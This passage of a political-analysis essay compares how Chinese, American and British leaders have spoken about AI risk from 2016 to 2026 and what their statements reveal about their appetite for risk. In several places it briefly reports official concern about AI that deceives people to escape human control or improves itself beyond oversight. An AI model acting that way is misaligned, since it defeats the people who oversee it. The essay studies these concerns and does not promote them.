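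Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, suggests that China's decision-makers treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. As Chinese models caught up, the country had more to gain from showing foreigners that it shared their worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". When Xi spoke about safety, he also complained that some countries were "overstretching" the idea of national security. The Associated Press took this as criticism of American limits on sharing technology (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*).

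### What Xi tells Chinese audiences

Xi has also warned Chinese audiences about AI, which makes signalling to foreigners a weaker explanation for his warnings. The January study session was a meeting of Chinese leaders. Lu reports that Xi gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days before the Shanghai speech. Xinhua also published the whole Shanghai speech in Chinese.

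The party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), left out his sentence about loss of control when it collected several of his comments on AI and industry for ordinary readers in *推动未来产业同新兴产业、传统产业相得益彰* ("Future, emerging and traditional industries should bring out the best in one another"). During a visit to a technology district of Beijing in February 2026, he told his hosts to use China's ability to concentrate resources on big tasks. He has called AI a "young" cause, and he wants the "fine steed" of AI to run both fast and steadily, an image he also used in Shanghai.

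One of the remarks is that places with the right conditions may explore AI but should go step by step. Because it appears in an article about industrial policy, this caution is most likely advice to local governments not to waste money on projects they cannot support. A leader can dislike that kind of waste and still accept a large gamble on the technology as a whole, so the remark is weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophic risk.

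### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the theory journal mentioned above, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally"), which contains a much stronger warning than anything in Xi's speeches. The article warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect during an intelligence explosion, and that there might even be risks to human survival.

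*Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also notes a dispute over how to translate the essay's phrase *智能爆发*. It can be translated as "intelligence explosion", a technical term for AI that improves itself faster and faster, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean a burst of progress. On either reading, the essay clearly refers to a threat to human survival.

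The essay is signed Qing Yuan, which may be a pseudonym, and gives no post or institution for the author. *Qiushi* does identify senior authors. In April it ran an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, which the consultancy Trivium China (2026) summarised as a list of six categories of threat to China. If a minister had signed the November essay, readers could have held that minister to what it said.

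Comparing the essay with Xi's Shanghai speech shows which parts are his. Some sentences quote him by name. Another repeats his words about inherent risks, early warning and human control almost exactly, without quotation marks. The sentence about human survival has no counterpart in the speech, and Qing Yuan does not attribute it to him. The essay also doesn't use Xi's word for loss of control, *失控* (*shikong*).

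The warning comes last in a list, after faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The proposed remedies are mild by comparison. Qing Yuan wants better tools for detecting risks, "red lines" that nobody may cross, and room for industry to experiment, and says countries should begin with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and public health. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down, and criticises export controls.

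Someone with authority evidently approved of the passage. On 27 November the journal's website reissued the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) and kept the sentence about human survival, so the editors are unlikely to have overlooked it. The reissue makes it more likely that the party now accepts such language. It adds almost no evidence about Xi, because editors can reprint a sentence that he has never discussed.

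Other officials had spoken quite differently two months earlier. In mid-September, China rejected American AI companies' warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke. She argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Chen Yixin had just published another essay, and The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reports that he described AI as an immediate risk to the party's hold on power. Yet a news report from the same week, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that the American companies described.

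The party may have changed its position between September and November. It may also allow several opinions, or it may reject extinction warnings from American companies while letting its own writers make them. The essay may also have been meant as a signal, since it appeared three days before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. One essay is not enough to show which explanation is right. If the phrase about human survival appears in a readout or in a speech by Xi, the case for treating it as the leadership's view will be far stronger.

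### A comparison with floods and earthquakes

Some of the language on AI safety in the 2025 text looks like what Xi uses for any danger. The calls for monitoring, early warning and better emergency plans also appear in the readout of a study session on natural disasters on 28 April 2026, in CSIS's *At the 25th Collective Study Session of the CCP Politburo*.

In other respects Xi was tougher about disasters, telling officials to practise "bottom-line thinking and extreme-scenario thinking", which means planning for the worst case, and to correct the habit of putting development before safety. The 2025 readout on AI has neither instruction. The Shanghai speech includes a phrase about a safety "bottom line" but no instruction to prepare for extreme scenarios, and it gives development and safety equal weight.

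A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a phrase suggests that the leadership sees AI as an exceptional danger rather than an ordinary one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drafters would mention monitoring and early warning 95 per cent of the time if the leadership saw an exceptional danger, and 80 per cent of the time if it saw an ordinary one. The phrase is then only about 1.2 times as likely to appear in the first case, so it is very weak evidence. If the figures for "loss of control" are 40 and 10 per cent, that phrase is four times as likely to appear in the first case, which makes it stronger evidence.

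The comparison is imperfect because the April 2026 session on disasters was entirely about safety, while the session on AI was also about growth. Stronger safety language was to be expected in the disaster session, and the idea of human control doesn't apply to an earthquake. Another promising but dangerous technology would be a fairer comparison, but the evidence there is mixed, because Xi had warned in January about losing control of future technologies in general.

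### The party's perception and Xi's attitude

Between 2018 and 2026 the party's leaders came to describe the dangers of AI as newer, more specific and more pressing, and by July 2026 the general secretary was willing to name loss of control in public. The changes appear in texts for both Chinese and foreign audiences and last from one text to the next, so diplomacy alone does not explain them well. The texts are still limited evidence of how the leaders perceive risk, because none gives odds that would show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

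They also make holding back riskier. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another contributor to DigiChina's 2025 forum, thought the Chinese leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. If Xi agrees, he is in Leader C's position, and racing could be the cautious choice for him. He could then sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want China to move as fast as it can.

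Only a choice between speed and safety would show Xi's attitude to risk, such as a statement that China will accept slower progress for more safety, or more danger for faster progress. In these texts he avoids that choice. Cautious and reckless leaders would both want a horse that runs fast and steadily, because it doesn't require them to give up either speed or safety.

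## Comparing presidents of one country: the United States from Obama to Trump

Xi Jinping has led China since before AI became a major political subject, so we cannot tell from China's record alone how much of its language about AI is his. The United States changed president three times between 2016 and 2026, from Barack Obama to Donald Trump to Joe Biden and back to Trump, while its constitution and its rivalry with China stayed in place. This makes a rough experiment possible, because if the official language changed with the president, the president may be the reason.

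Differences in what these presidents said about AI are hard to attribute to their own attitudes to risk, because each new president also brought a new party and new advisers, and AI had improved in the meantime. Trump's two separate terms help, because we can compare what the same president said before and after Biden's term.

### Obama in 2016

Obama discussed AI at length as guest editor of the November 2016 issue of *WIRED*. According to MIT News, he chose to talk about it with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, and they met at the White House, where the magazine's editor, Scott Dadich, moderated.

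Dadich mentioned the fear that AI might outrun human understanding, which he attributed to Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Obama started with dangers he thought more immediate. Because a computer could play the board game Go, he said, software for maximising profits on the New York Stock Exchange seemed within sight, and the first group to have it could bring down the market. He also imagined a self-teaching program meant only to obtain nuclear codes and launch missiles. He would tell his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and would ask it to worry instead about hostile groups breaking into computer systems. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, reprinted Obama's answer.

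Ito replied that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord and pull it out when they saw the takeover coming. The joke assumes that somebody will notice in time and that pulling the plug will work, so it is about how likely a disaster is. The word "yet" also ties his calm to the state of the technology in 2016. Neither the joke nor the word shows how much danger he would have accepted if he had thought the danger was close.

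On an arms race, he suggested that America tell other countries, "We're willing to restrain ourselves if you are willing to restrain yourselves." He added that Russia, China and Iran did not always share American values, which made the offer harder to carry out.

Obama was answering questions, but the interview was also part of a publicity effort. It appeared online on 12 October, the day the White House released a report on AI, and the University of Pittsburgh notes that it came just before a White House technology conference in that city. A committee of officials, the National Science and Technology Council, wrote the report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, quotes the report's account of a future in which people lose control of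 their destiny "at best" and are extinct "at worst". The committee concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy" and, according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016), thought general AI was decades away. Obama's view was so close to the committee's that his staff had probably briefed him from the same material.

### Trump's order of 2019

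On 11 February 2019 Trump signed his first major order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (The American Presidency Project, 2019). Most of it concerns research budgets, government data, technical standards and training for workers. It also calls for "safe testing" and public trust in AI, and mentions civil liberties seven times.

The order does not name China, but it calls for keeping "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" from acquiring American technology. It does not use the words "race", "dominance" or "risk". Apart from the provision on foreign acquisition, little in it would have looked out of place under Obama. It looks like the work of agencies with programmes to run, so it is weak evidence about Trump himself.

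### Biden's "promise and peril"

By the time Biden had to speak about AI, millions of people were using ChatGPT. In April 2023 a reporter asked him whether AI was dangerous. He gave an unscripted answer that it remained to be seen but could be, and he declined to estimate the odds.

Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October 2023, opened with the statement that AI had "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". According to the order, responsible use could make the world more prosperous and secure, but irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, put people out of work, stifle competition and threaten national security. Most of these were familiar harms that AI might make worse. A less familiar danger appeared further down, in the definition of the models that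 the order treated as most dangerous, which included any that could escape human control by deceiving people.

Biden's tone was cautious, but the order did not tell anyone to stop or slow down. It required companies that trained the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. A president with a strong appetite for risk could have signed the same requirement, because information is also useful to people who take risks. At the signing, Biden said that the country had to govern AI to gain its benefits and avoid its dangers. He again did not say how much of the benefits he would give up to reduce the dangers.

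### Trump from the campaign to the end of 2025

In December 2023 Trump promised a crowd in Iowa that he would cancel Biden's order. Two months later he told Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business that AI was frightening and perhaps the most dangerous thing there was. His example was a fake video in which he seemed to endorse a product. In June 2024 he agreed with the podcaster Logan Paul that AI was alarming, again because of fakes, but he also called it a kind of superpower and said that America had to stay ahead of China. People who repeat these remarks often report his alarm without mentioning the fakes, so the recordings are more reliable than secondhand accounts.

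Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and signed his own three days later. The new order (Federal Register, 2025) commits the country to "global AI dominance" and to AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and contains no warning about AI itself. It directs officials to review everything agencies did under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy.

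On 23 July 2025 Trump presented his AI Action Plan at an event called "Winning the AI Race". He said that America had started the race and would win it. He also complained about the word "artificial" and suggested renaming the technology, which he called genius. An order he signed that day, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), aimed to have other countries adopt American AI to secure "our continued technological dominance". His November order launching a scientific programme, quoted in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), described America as "in a race for global technology dominance".

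Trump's December order went furthest. It describes a race "with adversaries for supremacy" and calls Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, 2025). In it, Trump set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws they considered onerous. But he also asked Congress for a national framework that would protect children, and told the officials drafting that proposal not to propose overriding state child-safety laws.

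### "Super intelligence" in 2026

Trump's June 2026 order on testing advanced models restated his hostility to burdensome rules but also acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called him "the most forward leaning President on innovation in American history".

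Trump's most direct dismissal of the idea that AI could cause human extinction came in a post on his social network on 21 September (quoted in Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings*, 2026). He wrote that the people who had warned about global warming were now saying that "AI is going to kill us", and called this "more of a Hoax" than climate change. He predicted that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself". He also promised, "We will be careful", and said that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to". He repeated several of these lines in his speech to the United Nations the next day.

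On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but not existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The new term means whatever American law already defines as AI, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. An agency can therefore use "super intelligence" for a program that sorts forms, so the phrase no longer shows that an American official expects machines to surpass people. Anyone who counts words in official texts will need to treat uses after that date separately.

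The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the new name as official policy. According to Stanciuc, the White House argued that the old name implied that the tools merely copied human thinking. Trump had also asked his followers online to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". "Superior" had won at least one earlier poll, so he was probably looking for support for a name he already preferred.

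Six technology executives, including Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a document the same day. Stanciuc describes their signatures as part of the order that Trump posted, but Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the executives' accord as separate. Compton is more likely to be right, because an executive order needs only the president's signature. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) links to a report that Trump praised the accord as a "morally binding" pact in which the companies would regulate themselves. A company that broke it would face no legal penalty, but Trump's praise suggests that he objects less to caution than to the government enforcing it.

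He then tried to make everyone else use the name. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". *Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he did not say what would happen to them. Two days earlier, the Justice Department had told its staff to use the new term, though in court filings only "when appropriate". Musk announced that he would rename his AI business SpaceXSI. On 27 October Trump complained that *The Wall Street Journal* still used the old name and promised to ban the old name "in all relevant documents, and everything else".

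In early November Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", by which he almost certainly meant data centres rather than machines cleverer than people. *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (Previty, 2026) quotes more of the post, in which he offers to work with states that "want to become RICH by having them" and adds, "They are GOLD". The plural fits data centres but not super intelligence. Many towns were resisting data centres because of the electricity and water they use, and Trump was making a sales pitch to state governments. He did not discuss in the post how dangerous the technology might become.

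### Trump compared with himself

Each possible comparison holds some of the causes roughly constant while others change.

| Comparison | Roughly constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trump in February 2019 and in 2025 | Person, party, kind of text | Many advisers, the technology, Biden's order to react to |
| Trump in 2024 and in 2026 | Person, party | His office, some advisers, the technology |
| Biden and Trump in January 2025 | The technology, the rivalry with China | Person, party, advisers |
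| Obama in 2016 and Trump in 2026 | The country | Almost everything else |

Trump's orders are easier to compare with each other than with his interviews, because officials draft orders in much the same way each time. Three of the orders contain versions of the same sentence, which begins by declaring the policy of the United States.

| Order | What the country will "sustain and enhance" | How, or for what purpose |
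|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Its "leadership position" in AI | Through a coordinated federal strategy |
| January 2025 | Its "global AI dominance" | To promote "human flourishing", competitiveness and security |
| December 2025 | Its "global AI dominance" | Through a "minimally burdensome" national framework |

The 2025 orders evidently adapt the 2019 sentence, changing "leadership" to "dominance". A country can lead a field alongside strong partners, but dominance implies that the others are well behind. The orders also drop all the references to civil liberties.

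New advisers and a reaction against Biden probably account for most of the change between Trump's 2019 order and his two 2025 orders. Both 2025 orders give work to a "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", a post that did not exist in 2019 and that David Sacks, a technology investor, was the first to hold. The staff did not change completely, since Kratsios worked on technology policy in the White House in both terms. Trump also had a predecessor's AI policy to attack in 2025, which he had barely had in 2019. Neither a change of party nor a lasting trait of Trump's can explain the change, because he signed all three orders. Better technology could explain why dominance had become more attractive, but it should also have made safe testing seem more important, and the 2025 orders do not mention safe testing.

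Trump's spoken remarks of 2024 and his posts of 2026 contrast more sharply. In 2024 he was afraid of fake videos and called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing there was. In 2026 he was dismissing the danger of killer robots when he called the warnings a hoax. He could have believed both things, since they concern different dangers. Asking him the same question on both dates would have been a fairer test, but no reporter is known to have done so.

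Trump's move from candidate to president can also explain his change of tone. In 2024 he could use a danger that the government had failed to deal with as an argument against Biden. By 2026 he was responsible for the economy, and AI companies were investing heavily in it. He opposed Biden's order both before and after the interviews in which he sounded frightened, which suggests that his fear had little influence on the policy he wanted.

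Suppose, though, that he really did come to think AI less dangerous. His tolerance of danger could still be exactly what it was. In the gamble described earlier, racing was worth +100 if it went well and −1,000 if it ended in catastrophe, and holding back was worth 0. Imagine a risk-averse leader whose weight on success is the square of its probability. While he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, that weight is 0.8², or 0.64, and racing is worth

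−1,000 + 1,100 × 0.64 = −296,

so he holds back. If he later lowers his estimate to 3 per cent, the weight rises to 0.97², or about 0.94, and racing is worth about +35. He now races, although he still applies the same squaring rule to every gamble.

Trump's "won't happen" in Ireland and "Hoax" online are low estimates of this kind. Biden's estimate probably rose in 2023. He said in April that AI could be dangerous, and in October he signed an order about its "peril". By then his advisers had shown him ChatGPT, and he had seen and heard convincing fakes. Nothing in the record suggests that he had become less willing to take risks in general.

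### Democrats compared with Republicans

Biden gave his farewell address on 15 January 2025, eight days before Trump signed his order on AI dominance. Biden called AI perhaps the most consequential technology of all time and warned that without safeguards it could threaten people's rights, privacy and security. He also said that America, not China, had to lead the world in developing it. Trump's order kept the goal of leading but left out the safeguards. AI barely changed between the two texts, so changes in the technology cannot explain the difference.

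The two presidents therefore agreed about the competition and disagreed about what might go wrong. Biden's order lists bias alongside discrimination as something AI might do to people, while Trump's order describes ideological bias that developers put into AI on purpose. In the December 2025 order, Trump objects to a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" on the ground that it might force models to produce false results. Each side regards the other's remedy as a harm. They disagree about how good or bad the outcomes are, and two people could do so while being equally willing to take risks.

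Party is the obvious explanation for that disagreement, since Democrats and Republicans argue about discrimination in many other areas. It explains less convincingly how much regulation a president wants. Trump's 2019 order is closer in tone to Obama's policy than to his own 2025 orders. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI laws from a budget bill. Almost every Republican senator therefore opposed a version of the policy that Trump pursued by executive order five months later.

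The comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of party from that of the individual president, because Trump is the only Republican president in the period. Obama and Biden are also not fully independent cases, since they shared many advisers and Obama helped with Biden's order. A different Republican in 2025 might have repealed that order too, but the Senate vote suggests that another president might not have tried to block state regulation. Trump and his advisers explain the strength of his opposition to regulation better than his party does.

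### Early statements compared with late ones

Obama, Biden and Trump have all treated cyber attacks as a risk of AI. In 2016 Obama was afraid that somebody would use a capable program to break into computer systems. Biden's order covered models that could help with cyber attacks, and Trump's June 2026 order set up a process to measure how good models were at them. The three men are very different and come from two parties, so the best explanation for their shared concern is the technology itself. Obama had to imagine such a program, but Trump's officials could consider an existing one, Anthropic's Mythos.

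Technology also changed what presidents had to talk about. In 2016 a committee could put human extinction in the distant future, and few voters would have noticed. By September 2026 the heads of AI companies were asking for regulation and reporters were asking the president about it. Trump had to respond, but he or his staff chose to use the word "Hoax".

How much a president's statement about AI shows about his attitude to risk depends partly on when he made it. Obama's calm about machines taking over shows little about him, because in 2016 most people were calm about it, whether they were timid or bold. Trump was calm in 2026, when the companies building AI were warning about it and his own government was testing it for security agencies. A cautious person would have been less likely to sound so relaxed then, so Trump's calm is stronger evidence that he sees little danger, or that he wants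 others to see little.

### How much Trump's posts reveal

Trump's unscripted posts are arguably the best evidence of a president's personal attitude in the American record. Fewer people handle them than an order or a speech, and they contain things that a careful press office would have removed, such as the claim that people who use a common phrase are the enemy. His dislike of the word "artificial" goes back at least to his speech of July 2025, fourteen months before the naming order, so the idea was probably his own rather than a consultant's. He kept promoting AI although advisers had warned him that voters distrusted it, and he still opposed strong regulation after his party lost the November elections.

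The opposing argument is that the posts are bargaining and branding. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the new name as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Trump made his fortune partly by putting his name on buildings, and *The Art of the Deal*, the 1987 book that made him famous as a negotiator, recommends "truthful hyperbole" as a form of promotion, a phrase that came from his ghostwriter, Tony Schwartz. A seller who habitually exaggerates will say "100 percent" when he means that he is in favour. A negotiator may call people enemies, or threaten to ban a word, in order to settle for something less. Trump's assistant also prints out many of his posts for approval, so an observer seldom knows which sentences he wrote.

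Branding and conviction each explain most of Trump's posts. Branding is the stronger explanation for the naming campaign and the appeal to the states, where he was openly selling something. Conviction better explains his dislike of rules, because he has expressed it for years in interviews, orders and posts, to both friendly and unfriendly audiences. But even his sincere posts are about how likely disaster is or how much America stands to win. His refusal to sign the testing order in May 2026 is better evidence of his attitude to risk than any of the posts. But he soon accepted a milder version, which suggests there are limits to the danger he would tolerate for the sake of speed.

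## Comparing prime ministers: Britain since Sunak's 2023 warning

Three British prime ministers have made major statements on AI: Rishi Sunak, a Conservative who left office in July 2024, and then Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, both Labour. A British prime minister brings in far fewer officials than an American president does, and most of the civil servants who work on AI policy keep their jobs when the government changes. Staff turnover is therefore less likely to explain a change in language in London than in Washington. When Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, the governing party also stayed the same.

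### Sunak's warning

On 26 October 2023, six days before hosting a global summit on AI safety, Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London. In the official text, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he says that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of it completely. He quotes a statement by hundreds of experts that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then tells the public not to lose sleep over these extreme cases, because some experts think they will never happen. He says Britain's answer is "not to rush to regulate", because nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand.

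Journalists emphasised different parts of Sunak's speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, reported how severe the risks could be and suggested the nickname "Dr Doom". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* focused on how likely the risks were, and began with the assurance that they were nothing to lose sleep over.

Sunak could think the stakes are high and the odds of catastrophe low, and choose a mild policy, whether or not he dislikes risk. In the gamble used earlier, a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent would race either way, because he values racing at +89 if he is risk-neutral and at about +78 if he is risk-averse and squares the probability of success.

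Risk attitude would make more difference to how much a leader would pay for safety testing. Suppose a perfect test warned of a catastrophe in time to hold back, so that the worst outcome was 0 instead of −1,000. For the risk-neutral leader, the test would raise the value of the gamble from 89 to 99, so he would pay up to 10 for it. For the risk-averse leader, the value would rise from about 78 to 98, so he would pay about 20. But a risk-neutral leader who put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent would also pay 20. An observer who sees a government spending heavily on tests therefore can't tell whether its leader dislikes risk or thinks the danger is greater.

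Sunak called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology and said that the speech in his heart was about its opportunities. He had given something like that speech four months earlier, when he told a technology audience that Britain had to act quickly at a moment of huge opportunity (Sunak, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). Contrasting the easy speech with the right one also suited him politically. He was behind in the polls, his party's slogan that autumn was about long-term decisions, and he told the Royal Society audience that they could trust him to make "the right long-term decisions".

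### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Sunak had wanted a first international statement on the risks of AI, and the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They also backed a scientific report on the subject, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later led. Leading AI companies agreed to let governments test new models, but no law required them to.

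In his speech, Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute, which was to do Britain's testing. It grew out of a taskforce that he had given £100 million, which he said was more than any other country was spending on AI safety. In the same speech he promised almost £1 billion for a supercomputer and another £100 million for AI in medicine. So even Sunak, who had talked about extinction, was committing about ten times as much money to using and advancing AI as to checking it.

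### Starmer and the far bigger risk

Starmer made his main statement on AI on 13 January 2025, when he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Starmer said he had asked Clifford for the review, but Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, told Parliament that he himself had commissioned it. Both dated the request to July 2024, soon after Labour took office.

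In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), Starmer calls AI "the global race of our lives" and asks whether Britain will be an "AI maker or AI taker". He promises data centres, faster planning permission and twenty times as much public computing power. He says Britain will "test and understand AI before we regulate it", which is close to Sunak's position.

Near the end, Starmer comes closer than Sunak did to recommending an attitude to risk. He says that people who fear "a small risk" often miss a massive opportunity, and that the "far bigger risk" is that others will leave Britain behind. He wants government to be "emboldened to take risks". He is talking about public services, though out of context he could seem to be weighing growth against extinction and choosing growth. He once ran the Crown Prosecution Service, and he recalls how new technology makes staff fearful. The small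 risk he had in mind was probably a new system going wrong in a hospital or a job centre. He also argues for boldness by comparing dangers, so a cautious person who accepted the comparison would agree with him.

A month later Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, which called for AI to be safe, secure and trustworthy. Startups Magazine attributes this to concerns about national security and global governance. The British government complained that the text dealt with both too thinly. The refusal is weak evidence of Starmer's attitude to risk, because a cautious government could reject a statement for doing too little and a bold one could reject it for promising too much.

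On 14 February 2025, days after the summit, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI *Security* Institute. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the new name reflected a focus on national security and crime. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* reports. This was not quite true, because the government also said the institute would no longer focus on bias. Sunak had asked it to cover everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". Starmer's government removed some of the milder work and kept the extreme risks, although dropping the word "safety" suggests the opposite.

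### The bill that did not come

Labour had promised a law on AI. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Deniston, Edwards and Bond, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). This wording committed ministers to very little, and their list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

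Officials worked on a short bill that would have required companies to submit large models to the institute before release. Ministers postponed it from the end of 2024 to summer 2025 at the earliest, and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told MPs that there was "no bill at the moment". IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention such a bill. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the government had instead spread AI measures among other bills, including one that lets businesses test new products in controlled "sandboxes".

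### Two prime ministers in 2026

Starmer returned to London Tech Week on 8 June 2026 and said Britain could ignore AI, remove "the guardrails completely", or take a third path that supported companies and shared the rewards. He associated removing the guardrails with neglected communities, concentrated wealth and power, and an unsafe internet for children. The official text, *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*, is presented as an exact transcript, but a note reading "Political content redacted" replaces some words where he introduces the third path. Civil servants remove party-political content from government websites, so anyone studying how he contrasted himself with his opponents would need a recording.

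Starmer resigned that summer, and Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, took office on 20 July (AsiaOne, *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns*, 2026). Burnham gave his strongest warning on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that hit the Department for Work and Pensions a week earlier. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

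Burnham's larger worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. In a transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he says that this prospect seems to have come "a lot closer in recent months", and he reads from a letter by the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026). They believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" (*Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, The Straits Times, 2026).

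Burnham was answering a question, but he had prepared his answer. He told MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" and was not giving them "off-the-cuff comments". His office published the same four principles that afternoon: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI for good. In the published statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that the world is "approaching" a dangerous tipping point, by which he means AI that could build itself without human control. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) quotes him telling the MPs, "We're at the tipping point", meaning that AI could start to do significant harm. The spoken version makes the danger sound nearer but less extreme.

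He proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for 2027, when Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies. His government is moving more slowly at home. It will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

| | Sunak, October 2023 | Starmer, January 2025 | Burnham, November 2026 |
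|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Conservative | Labour | Labour |
| Main danger | Losing control of AI, even extinction | Falling behind other countries | AI that improves itself beyond human control |
| Odds | "Most unlikely" | None given for catastrophe | Closer than before, but "highly uncertain" |
| Law on advanced AI | No rush | Test first | International agreement first |
| Institute | Founds it | Keeps it and soon renames it | Gives it more money |

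The main danger changes completely from one column to the next, but the position on legislation barely does.

### Why the tone changed

The simplest explanation is that the three men differ in personal outlook, but this is hard to test because each spoke on a different kind of occasion. Sunak was introducing a safety summit, Starmer was introducing a plan for growth, and Burnham was facing MPs after a cyberattack. Much of the contrast between Sunak and Starmer disappears when they address the same audience. At London Tech Week, Sunak spoke of a huge opportunity in 2023, and Starmer said in 2026 that Britain was on the "precipice of something truly extraordinary".

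Starmer wanted growth, and Fortune (2025) described the action plan as a way to "spark Britain's flagging economy". The economy was also weak in late 2023, when Sunak chose to talk about danger, so economic need alone cannot explain the difference. Growth may have mattered more to Starmer because he had just won an election promising it and had years to deliver it, while Sunak had little time left.

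Advisers shaped the texts. RUSI's *Shifting the UK's AI Focus* calls the plan a personal success for Clifford, who had also helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit. Clifford was able to serve both Sunak, who warned of extinction, and Starmer, who promised an AI superpower, probably because they asked him for different things. Starmer asked for a review of how to "seize the opportunities of AI", and that request largely set the plan's tone.

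De Zoete's career is better evidence for the influence of advisers. He advised Sunak on AI in 2023 and signed the letter that Burnham read out in 2026, so he was connected to both speeches that expressed alarm. But Starmer had such advice too. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became his AI adviser in 2025, and he still gave an upbeat speech the following June. Burnham has since made Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to his AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

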